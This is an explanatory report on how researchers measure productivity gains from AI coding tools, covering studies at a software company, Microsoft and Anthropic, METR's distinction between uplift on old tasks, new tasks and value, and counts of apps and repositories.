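Users also change how much they let an agent do alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve all of its actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users do so more often. The article attributes the growth in autonomy to a combination of trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product.

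### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed study of practice and models in one workplace follows a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineering organisation to set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much each developer could use them.

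*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs. It also draws on logs of each developer's use of Cursor, from February 2025, and Claude Code, from July 2025. Its estimates include only the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the logs, 451 of them used at least one of the two tools and 113 used neither.

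Comparing the 451 with the 113 directly would be misleading, because even before early adopters used AI, their PR counts were nearly two standard deviations above those of other developers. He and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences, the method Hua applied to the loss of Fable 5. Suppose a developer opens 20 PRs a month before adopting AI and 26 afterwards, a 30 percent rise. If colleagues whose AI use didn't change went from 20 to 22 in the same months, a 10 percent rise, the estimated effect of adoption is 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18x.

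Developers at this company adopted AI in different months, so the researchers lined up each one's record around their own first month of use. Economists call this a staggered design. A company-wide deadline or holiday then falls at a different point in each developer's record, which makes it easier to tell apart from the effect of adoption. The basic equation is

log(*y*) = *α* + *β*₁ × Adopted + *β*₂ × Post

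Here *y* is the number of PRs a developer opens in a month, and *α* is a separate starting level for each developer. Adopted is 1 in months when the logs show AI use and 0 otherwise. Post is 1 after the June 2025 announcement. In a stricter version, He and colleagues replaced Post with a separate level for every calendar month, which removes anything that affected all developers equally that month.

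The method assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have changed the same way their colleagues' did. Adopters' PR counts were flat relative to the comparison group in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption. But that check can't detect developers who became more ambitious in the same month they started using AI.

### How large the gain was

The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month between January and April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers active throughout the period raised their output 2.3-fold, so new hires do not explain the rise. The company did not reach its target until the tenth month.

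He and colleagues then asked how much of each developer's gain arrived at adoption and how much came later. They added a term for *L*, the total number of AI-written lines that the developer had accumulated by the end of the previous month:

log(*y*) = *α* + *β*₁ × Adopted + *β* × log(1 + *L*) + *θ* × Post

The table shows what each term contributed at the level of use in April 2026.

| | Basic version, log points | Output multiplied by | With calendar-month levels, log points | Output multiplied by |
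|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 0.14 | 1.15 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| Accumulated use | 0.45 | 1.57 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Announcement | −0.05 | 0.95 | | |
| Total | 0.54 | 1.72 | 0.38 | 1.46 |

He and colleagues prefer the more cautious figure of 1.46x, which is lower than the raw 2.09x because it leaves out the general rise in output across the company. The announcement seems to have had little effect, except by prompting people to start using AI.

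They also estimated a single average effect of adoption, covering both new and long-standing users, with several methods.

| Method | Log points | Rise in PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic equation | 0.354 | 42% |
| Basic equation, adopters only | 0.369 | 45% |
| Separate level for each calendar month | 0.201 | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.162 | 18% |
| Borusyak and colleagues | 0.132 | 14% |

The last two methods address a known flaw in the standard regression, which partly compares late adopters with earlier adopters whose output may still be rising because of AI. The two newer methods compare each adopter only with people who have not adopted yet. The estimate from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimate from the other is barely distinguishable from zero at the looser 10 percent level.

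These lower figures are probably underestimates. He and colleagues point out that output rose steeply across the whole company in early 2026, and both methods treat that rise as unrelated to AI. The comparison group also included some AI users, since 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had opened at least one PR that the company had labelled as AI-made. Counting those developers as adopters, and dating some other adoptions earlier, raised the basic estimate from 0.354 to 0.410. There is therefore good evidence that AI use raised the number of PRs, but the average effect could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent, and higher for long-standing users.

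### The fake model release

Anthropic released three important coding models during the study: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. To separate them from practice, He and colleagues replaced the adoption term with a step for each release:

log(*y*) = *α* + *γ*₁ × Sonnet 4.5 + *γ*₂ × Opus 4.5 + *γ*₃ × Opus 4.6 + *β* × log(1 + *L*) + *θ* × Post

Each step is 0 before the release and 1 from the first full month after it. If a new model makes developers more productive, the coefficient on its step should be positive when accumulated use is held constant.

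Then they ran a placebo test, replacing the three real releases with a single fake one in August 2025, when no new model came out. If the method worked, the fake release should have had no effect.

| Step | Log points | Change in PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.123 | −12% |
| Opus 4.5 | −0.208 | −19% |
| Opus 4.6 | +0.613 | +85% |
| Fake release, August 2025 | −0.236 | −21% |

The fake release had a larger effect than either of the first two real ones. Taken literally, the results would mean that two better models each made developers less productive and that the third nearly doubled their output. Adding controls for seasonal patterns such as holidays made the three steps smaller but did not change their signs. He and colleagues conclude that the steps reflect other changes over the calendar year, and that the effects of the three models can't be separated from those changes.

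The jump for Opus 4.6 is much larger than the fake effect, so the placebo test doesn't prove that the model had no effect. But the jump covers only March and April 2026, when developers' use of AI was rising steeply. Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The logs don't include which model each developer used. He and colleagues doubt that better logs would solve the problem, because developers took up each model gradually while also using AI more.

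### What "accumulated use" may contain

Accumulated use accounts for most of the measured gain, but the placebo test doesn't support the conclusion that practice matters more than better models. If the effect of better models can't be separated from the effect of calendar time, the term for accumulated use may include some of the models' effect.

Suppose that practice has no effect on output, but new models and tools raise every AI user's output by 0.05 log points a month. After nine months, a user's output is 0.45 log points higher. That user has also accumulated tens of thousands of AI-written lines, so a regression without a good measure of model quality would attribute the gain to accumulated use. Including developers who never adopt AI doesn't correct this error, because they show only how output changes over time without AI, and better models help only the people who use them.

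The calendar-month version deals with part of the problem, because it compares developers with different amounts of accumulated use in the same month. This reduces the contribution of accumulated use from 0.45 to 0.27 log points. Practice may explain some of the remainder. But developers who use AI heavily may also get more out of each new model, and a productive developer accumulates more AI-written lines by writing more code. He and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association, and trust its direction more than its size.

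The equation also uses the logarithm of accumulated lines, so the early lines count most. Dividing 0.45 by the fitted slope of 0.041 gives about 11, which is the natural logarithm of roughly 60,000 lines. Half of the 0.45 comes from about the first 250 lines, which an agent can write in a single session, while going from 30,000 lines to 60,000 adds only 0.03. In this equation, much of the gain from "accumulated use" therefore arrives within weeks of adoption.

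Measured from each developer's own start, actual output reached 1.51 times its earlier level after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. Most of the rise after the third month came between the sixth and ninth, whereas people usually learn fastest at first. The fitted slope could explain that rise only if accumulated lines had grown more than 400-fold in those three months.

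For a developer who started in July 2025, the three measurements fall in October, January and April. The late surge then coincides with the release of Opus 4.6, the steep rise in spending and a change in how the company reviewed code. This pattern fits a change in early 2026 better than it fits steady practice. It may also explain the odd signs in the placebo table: the equation predicts large gains from use in autumn 2025, the first release steps subtract them, and the last one adds them back in spring. But the evidence is limited because the later figures describe a smaller group. Only people who had adopted by July 2025 could reach nine months of use before the data ended, and some of them had started months earlier with Cursor.

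Heavier current use is another possible explanation. A developer who has accumulated many AI-written lines usually also runs more agents today, and someone who hands AI ten tasks a week will gain more than an equally skilled person who hands over two. A study by He and colleagues found that the quarter of developers who used AI most pulled well ahead of the rest in output after adoption. But it grouped developers by how much they ended up using AI, so high output may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it.

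### Split pull requests and longer hours

A target based on PR counts gives developers a reason to divide the same work into more PRs. He et al. found little sign that developers did this. The median PR grew from 35 to 61 lines between early 2025 and April 2026, and the share of PRs with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 percent. In the basic model, the number of lines changed per developer rose faster than the number of PRs.

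The comparison of changed lines is less convincing when the estimate includes a separate level for each calendar month. Adoption is then associated with about 15 percent more PRs but only 6 percent more changed lines, and the second figure is not distinguishable from zero. AI also tends to write longer code, so bigger PRs don't prove that each one contains more work. PR counts can't show whether the extra PRs were worth as much as the old ones.

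The researchers also sorted PRs by type, using titles and branch names. At the April 2026 level of use, new features per developer had risen 2.1-fold, bug fixes 2.6-fold and routine maintenance 1.9-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all PRs. Features and bug fixes rose more than maintenance, so easy chores do not account for the increase.

Longer hours explain some of the gain. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1 before the announcement, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. Extra days account for at most a third of the jump at adoption and a fifth of the total gain. The true shares are probably lower, because the researchers counted active days from timestamps, and each additional PR adds a timestamp that can make another day count as active.

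### Newer code and busier reviewers

Adoption raised output by 44 percent in repositories (code projects) created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the 12 percent estimate is compatible with no effect. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. The weak result for older code resembles that of METR's first trial, in which experienced developers on mature projects were slower with AI.

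Because of this gap, output can also rise without better models or more practice if more of the work moves to newer repositories. Suppose the effects stay at 44 percent in newer repositories and 12 percent in older ones. A company that splits its work evenly between them gains 28 percent on average, and one that does three quarters of its work in newer repositories gains 36 percent. At the company in the study, the number of repositories grew from about 500 to more than 1,000 during the study period.

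Engineers at all levels of seniority had fairly similar gains, but managers' output rose by 86 percent, from a low base. Managers who had written little code went back to writing some, so their increase partly reflects a change in how they spent their time.

Reviewing the new code became a bottleneck. The number of PRs grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the number of PRs per reviewer roughly doubled. The company closed the gap largely by automating reviews. The share of PRs that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer commented on about as many PRs as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

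PRs labelled as AI-made took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable PRs by the same author. For the slowest tenth of all merged PRs, the time from first commit to merging peaked at around 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026, when more PRs began to bypass human review. The company did not see a jump in reversed changes, although that is a crude measure of quality.

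He and colleagues deliberately included automated review in the measured effect of AI at this company, because they wanted the total effect of adoption as it happened. But this adds another possible explanation for the rise in output besides practice and better models, since automated review changed in the same months. More skilled developers or better coding models would have raised output less if every PR had still needed a careful human review.

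### Comparing busy and quiet AI weeks at Microsoft

A much larger study avoids part of the problem by comparing weeks instead of years. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers through 43 weeks of 2025. It compared weeks when an engineer made heavy use of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, with weeks when the same engineer didn't use it. The regression adjusts for lasting differences between engineers, for week-to-week changes that affect everyone, and for hours spent in coding software and web browsers.

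| Copilot interactions in the week | Share of all weeks | PRs compared with no use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | |
| 1 to 41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
| 42 to 164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

The week levels remove any model improvement that helped everyone in the sample equally. The result is therefore close to an average uplift for 2025, about 1.4x in the heaviest weeks. Heilman and colleagues give one figure for the whole period, which doesn't show whether the uplift was larger in December than in February.

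They tested several other explanations. Using Microsoft's AI features in programs such as Word and Teams, which shouldn't help with code, had almost no relation to an engineer's PR count. An engineer's Copilot use also did little to predict how many PRs teammates completed, so shared deadlines are an unlikely cause. The effect was strongest for large PRs (seven or more files), which rose by 70 percent in the weeks of heaviest Copilot use.

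Copilot use in the previous week had no effect once the regression included use in the current week. Heilman and colleagues designed this test to detect productive spells that last several weeks, and the result is not good evidence against practice. One week adds little to the skill of someone who has used the tool for months, so the test would miss a learning effect that builds up slowly.

Two details suggest that weeks when engineers used Copilot may have been more productive for other reasons too. Output was already 21 percent higher in weeks with between 1 and 41 interactions, which seems a large effect for so little help. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' PRs in weeks with heavy use. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that engineers weren't simply shifting time from reviewing to writing code. It could equally mean that these were generally productive weeks,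 since help with writing code doesn't obviously speed up reviewing.

The Microsoft figure of about 1.4x and He and colleagues' 1.46x measure different things, so the small difference between them doesn't show how fast uplift is growing. The Microsoft figure compares weeks with and without Copilot at the same number of coding hours, and it excludes Copilot's command-line agent. He and colleagues compare developers' output before adoption with their output in April 2026, by which time AI had helped write most of the company's PRs.

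### A larger rise at Anthropic

Anthropic has reported a much faster rise among its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. The researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not during the study period, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Across the company, commits per engineer rose about 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026.

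Other departments' output rose much less over the same five months. Deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7-fold and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold. The models improved for all of these employees at once, so much of the difference between 1.4 and 5.1 probably comes from the kind of work, how heavily each department used agents, and what the company counted as output. An agent can produce many small commits, while each hire requires a candidate to accept the job.

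## When more output is not the same as more value

Counting commits or pull requests gives each one equal weight. This is misleading when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others, because people then spend more of their time on the tasks that have become faster. Researchers call this shift task substitution. It can make output rise much faster than the value of the work, and make steady progress in AI look like an acceleration.

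### Three measures of uplift

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) separate three quantities that people often confuse when they say how much AI helps them. A person's old tasks are the ones they would do on a typical day without AI. Their new tasks are the ones they do on a typical day once AI is available, whether or not a given task involves AI.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
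- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Uplift in value is the value of a day's work with AI, divided by the value of a day's work without it.

Under assumptions described below,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR illustrates this with a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Documents and pull requests (PRs) each take her an hour to write, and she writes four of each a day. AI then halves the time a PR takes but doesn't speed up documents. If she still spends half her day on each, she now writes four documents and eight PRs.

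Her old tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. Her new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. The uplift in value depends on how well extra PRs make up for a lack of documents. If we make the simple assumption that value equals the square root of the product of documents and PRs, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

The three measures differ more as the speed-up grows. If a PR used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. An engineer could truthfully report any of these figures for the same tool in the same week.

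The rise in value lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks because people choose their tasks. Suppose the uplift on old tasks is 1.33. With AI, the engineer could do 1.33 times as much of everything she used to do, which would be worth 1.33 times as much, so if she picks a different mix, it must be worth at least that. Now suppose the uplift on new tasks is 1.5. Without AI, she could have done two thirds of her present work in a day. She chose a different mix then, so that mix was worth at least two thirds of what she produces now, and value can have risen at most 1.5-fold. Economists have known the same result for prices since the 1920s. The cost of last year's shopping basket overstates the rise in the cost of living because shoppers switch away from whatever has become more expensive, and the cost of this year's basket understates it.

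The argument relies on the assumptions that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people know where AI helps them and choose accordingly. METR's first trial casts doubt on the second assumption, since its developers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. People also take on tasks to practise with a new tool, or because they enjoy using it. METR notes that these habits could even reverse the order.

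### How steady progress can look like acceleration

The choice of measure also affects the apparent growth rate. Suppose the speed-up on PRs in METR's first example doubles every period, and the engineer always spends half her time on PRs.

| Speed-up on PRs | Uplift on old tasks | Growth | Uplift in value | Growth | Uplift on new tasks | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.00 | | 1.00 | | 1.00 | |
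| 2x | 1.33 | 33% | 1.41 | 41% | 1.50 | 50% |
| 4x | 1.60 | 20% | 2.00 | 41% | 2.50 | 67% |
| 8x | 1.78 | 11% | 2.83 | 41% | 4.50 | 80% |
| 16x | 1.88 | 6% | 4.00 | 41% | 8.50 | 89% |

In this example, AI improves and value grows, both at constant rates. But the uplift on old tasks seems to be slowing, while the uplift on new tasks accelerates. A company that asks its staff every quarter how long their current work would have taken without AI is measuring the uplift on new tasks, so it could find an acceleration here even though neither the models' improvement nor the growth in the work's value is speeding up.

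The constant 41 percent comes from the square-root formula. If extra PRs replaced documents less well than the formula assumes, growth in value would also slow.

### Tasks done only because AI made them cheap

The gap is widest for work that nobody would have done by hand, which Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks". One of the two researchers started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in a single attempt. With earlier tools, it had not been worth the effort. An app that would have taken him months now takes minutes, which feels like an enormous gain. But he had written almost no personal software before, which they take as a sign that he did not value it highly compared with the effort. For such tasks, the uplift on new tasks can exceed the uplift in value by any factor.

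METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. If the week has 40 hours, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI (36 plus 120), an uplift of 3.9 on new tasks. If the website is worth as much to the academic as 6 hours of ordinary work, the uplift in value is 42/40, or 1.05.

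In August 2025, Anthropic's staff said that 27 percent of the tasks they did with Claude would not have been done without it, as the Japanese technology writer かわさき reports in *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開*. Many of these tasks were small fixes and improvements that had never been worth an engineer's time.

Some of this work may still be valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. That is an estimate of labour, while the value of the fixes depends on how much trouble the errors were causing.

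Task substitution also affects estimates for the whole economy. In 2025 two Anthropic economists estimated that Claude could raise productivity by about 17 percent. They found that people regularly used it for tasks making up 11 percent of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80 percent, a fivefold speed-up. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives about 0.17. The logarithm represents a middle case between old and new tasks, in which people keep spending the same share of their time on each kind of work.

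METR thinks the result is probably too high. The 11 percent is made up of broad categories, such as preparing reports and memos, each containing many different jobs. People bring Claude the jobs where it saves the most time, including some they would otherwise have skipped, so a fivefold speed-up on those jobs doesn't mean a fivefold speed-up on everything in the category.

### A survey that asks about speed and value separately

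METR tried to measure the gap between speed and value by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked them how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked about value in three ways, such as how many copies of them, working without AI, a team would need to hire to replace them.

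The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. Value was lower than speed, as the inequality predicts, although METR had expected a wider gap. Answers to the value questions also differed from one another more than they should have. Two questions about almost the same quantity, worded differently, produced noticeably different answers.

METR asked one of its value questions about three dates. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x in March 2027. Taken literally, these figures imply that growth in uplift will slow from 54 percent in the first year to 25 percent in the second, but they are weak evidence about whether growth is slowing or accelerating, because the first figure is a memory and the last is a guess.

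The sample is a bigger problem. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. About 70 percent of participants received payment, $200 on average. People who think a lot about AI were probably more likely to answer, and participants who used AI more reported higher gains.

The participants may also have overestimated their gains. METR examined seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It had doubts about two more, because what they said AI did for them didn't match its own sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed more quantity than value. It had too little information about the other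 two. METR's own employees, who know its research on overestimation, gave the lowest figures of any group. They may be better calibrated or may have overcorrected.

METR hopes to survey the same people again. It could then compare their answers in March 2027 with their forecasts, and a change in the median would no longer reflect a change in who responds.

### Days that hold more than 24 hours of work

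Epoch AI looked for uplift in the public repository where OpenAI develops Codex, which records each change and when its author made it. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long every merged pull request (PR) would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then spread each PR's hours over the days the contributor worked on it and totaled the hours for each of 41 core contributors.

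A contributor-day is one person's work on one day. If that work is estimated to take more than 24 hours, nobody could have done it by hand in that day.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more | Interval for 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% | 0.7 to 5.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0.3 to 1.8% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% | 0.5 to 2.0% |
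| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 4.1 to 6.5% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% | 6.8 to 9.9% |

Epoch AI's headline result is a rise from 2 to 8 percent in a year. The starting point is unreliable, since 2 percent of 101 days is just two days, and the share fell before it rose. The increase since late 2025 is much better supported. It happened in the same months as the jump in pull requests at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Better models, more practice and heavier use could all have caused either increase.

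The share of days above a high threshold also exaggerates changes in the typical day. If the estimated hours follow a lognormal distribution, with many short days and a long tail of very full ones, the shares above 12 and 24 hours imply that the median day rose from about 3.8 hours of work in the last quarter of 2025 to about 6.3 in the second quarter of 2026. That is an increase of about two thirds, while the share of days above 24 hours rose eightfold.

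Epoch AI regards its results as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently. METR gave the same reason when discussing its staff's Claude Code records. For example, if a contributor asks an agent for a thorough set of tests that nobody would have written by hand, all the hours it would have taken to write them still count as time saved.

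The hour estimates are rough. The three models ranked PRs in nearly the same order, but for the median PR the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates are too high by the same factor, many of the days estimated at more than 24 hours of work actually had less, though the upward trend would remain. Epoch AI also inferred working days from commit dates and had no record of actual working time to check against.

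### Anthropic's counts of code

The most widely quoted figure for output at an AI company comes from Anthropic, whose engineers merged 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Code per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, then reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. In one place, Anthropic instead gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would change the comparison because output was already climbing in 2025.

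The company adds that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The figure is also an average, total code divided by the number of contributors, so a small group running many agents could account for much of the rise.

In October 2026 Anthropic published a far higher figure in its filing for a stock market listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. This may not be comparable with the earlier figure, which counts merged lines, because the filing refers to code "contributed" without defining the word. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that a contribution could be a line, an edit or a set of changes,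 and that Anthropic does not disclose how much of the code goes into use without human rework. Taken at face value, the figures imply that output grew 2.3-fold, then 1.4-fold, then at least 5.6-fold in successive quarters. A jump as large as the last one could come from better models or from a change in what the company counts.

The filing also shows that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. This figure is no better a measure of what each engineer achieves, because Anthropic's headcount was growing and it uses Claude to run experiments and process training data as well as to write code.

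Claude wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 and more than 90 percent of contributions in September. These shares are even harder to interpret than the totals. A 90 percent share could mean that engineers write as much as ever and Claude adds nine times as much, or that the total hasn't changed and engineers write a tenth of what they used to. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written in late 2025, Redwood Research guessed that a 90 percent share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code. A reader objected that this would require the quality of merged code to have fallen sharply, even though developers at good companies remain responsible for what they submit.

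Anthropic has one measure that comes closer to value. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with their output without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. In principle, that condition excludes Cadillac tasks. The median answer was four times as much output with the model. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

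### From code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what 8 times as much code would mean for the whole of a researcher's output. He assumes that research requires code and other work, such as planning experiments and discussing results, and that AI speeds up only the code. The simplest version is the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use for products that need more than one input:

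research output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, about the median of what the people he asked thought reasonable. If they produce *M* times as much code and other work stays the same, the uplift is *M*^*β*. For 8 times as much code, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

This formula builds in an assumption about how well code can replace other work. Kwa relaxes it with a more general formula that has an extra parameter, the elasticity of substitution *σ*. When *σ* is low, a researcher who has plenty of code but little time to think gains almost nothing from more code. When it is high, extra code can make up for less of everything else. If *g* is the speed-up per hour of coding and *U* is the uplift in research output, then

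*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *β*]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1)

For each value of *σ*, Kwa found the speed-up that would produce 8 times as much code, and then the corresponding uplift. When *σ* is 1, the calculation reduces to the simple formula.

| *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
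| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code can replace other work, because the amount of code already reflects how researchers have rearranged their time. If code is a poor replacement, they spend less time on it once it becomes fast, so producing 8 times as much takes an enormous speed-up, which frees most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a less than fivefold speed-up is enough. The differences in speed-up and in time spent coding almost cancel out.

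They cancel this neatly only when code output rises by a factor close to *e*² (about 7.4), and 8 is near that. With the 45x from Anthropic's filing, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 when *σ* is 0.5, 6.7 when it is 1, and 12.2 when it is 2. So even if the new figure measures the same thing as the old one, the resulting estimate of researcher uplift is much less certain.

The share of time spent on coding matters far more than substitutability. In the simple formula, 8 times as much code gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30 percent of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70 percent. If AI also made their other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

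### Verbose and low-value code

Kwa's estimate treats a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines on tasks that allowed AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. If AI lengthens code by the same factor at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of about 2.1.

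Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. AI was already writing most of the code at Anthropic when output was 2.5 times the old level, and later models are not much wordier, so he thinks something else must explain most of the rise from 2.5x to 8x.

That reasoning is less convincing for code that works but isn't worth much. Each better model makes more tasks easy enough to start, so the share of low-value code could have kept rising after AI took over most of the coding. Kwa gives examples from METR's office, such as building a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check.

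He partly allows for this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that AI speeds up the high-stakes part much less. This lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, and correcting for verbosity as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08. The calculation still depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly, but some may write more code simply because it has become more fun.

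Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with 2.5x as a reasonable central guess. His colleague Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's first trial, also finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in useful code is nearer 2.5-fold. The simple formula would then give a productivity uplift of only 1.6x. An eightfold rise in code therefore corresponds to roughly a 1.6- to 3-fold rise in what researchers get done. The pace of AI progress also depends on computing power.

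Taking the square root lowers the growth rate but doesn't remove an acceleration. If growth in code per engineer really did accelerate in 2026, and the mix of useful and useless code stayed the same, growth in research output accelerated too. We can't tell from a count of lines whether the mix stayed the same.

### Apps and repositories

Finished products should be a better guide to value than lines of code, because someone has to think each one is worth publishing. Several public counts now run into 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) collects figures from GitHub, which hosts most of the world's open-source code. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimates the number of new apps in Apple's App Store. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley) reports the firm's figure for early 2026, and *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* (Digital Trends) gives the firm's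 figure for downloads. The total for all GitHub commits comes from Anthropic's essay.

| What is counted | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Public commits credited to an AI tool | September 2025 to September 2026 | 19.8-fold |
| All commits on GitHub | 2025 to the annual pace in mid-2026 | about 14-fold |
| New App Store apps | Q1 2025 to Q1 2026 | +84% |
| Uploads ("pushes") of public code | Q1 2025 to Q1 2026 | +80% |
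| New public repositories | latest 12 months against the 12 before | +67% |
| App Store downloads | first half of 2026, on the year | +2% |

Commits count as AI-credited only if developers include a line crediting AI, so part of the rise may come from more developers including one. Demirer and colleagues found that individual developers' gains shrank at each step from code to release, and the other rows show the same pattern on a larger scale. Commits have multiplied, new products have less than doubled, and downloads have hardly changed.

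Growth in new app releases is accelerating. Releases rose by 30 percent in 2025, to nearly 600,000, and by 84 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Developers released about 560,000 apps in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the year's total would pass the record of 890,000 set in 2016. The boom that year had nothing to do with AI, which shows that fashions and store policies also affect the number of releases.

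Much of the increase probably comes from new builders. Digital Trends attributes the surge to vibecoding, in which people with no programming background build an app by describing it to an AI tool. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024. Better models do let people who could not program before build a first app, but wider use alone can also make the total accelerate.

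Demirer and colleagues checked whether people used the new software. Across four marketplaces, they found that releases grew clearly in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, recovered modestly in Google's Play Store, and changed little on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. In the three stores where they could follow usage, each month's new apps were used no more in their first three months than earlier apps had been. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

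Low quality could explain these figures, but so could limited attention. People have only so many hours to spend on apps, and they may not notice a good one in a crowded store. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. In either case, users had not yet shown much demand for the extra apps.

An extreme example from autumn 2026 is the Craft suite, a set of 12 open-source programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. In 12 days its contributors, most of them working with AI, made 11,760 commits and produced 2.6 million lines of code. But in its own roadmaps, the project classes all 12 programs as early versions and rates the median one as 50 percent ready for real work.

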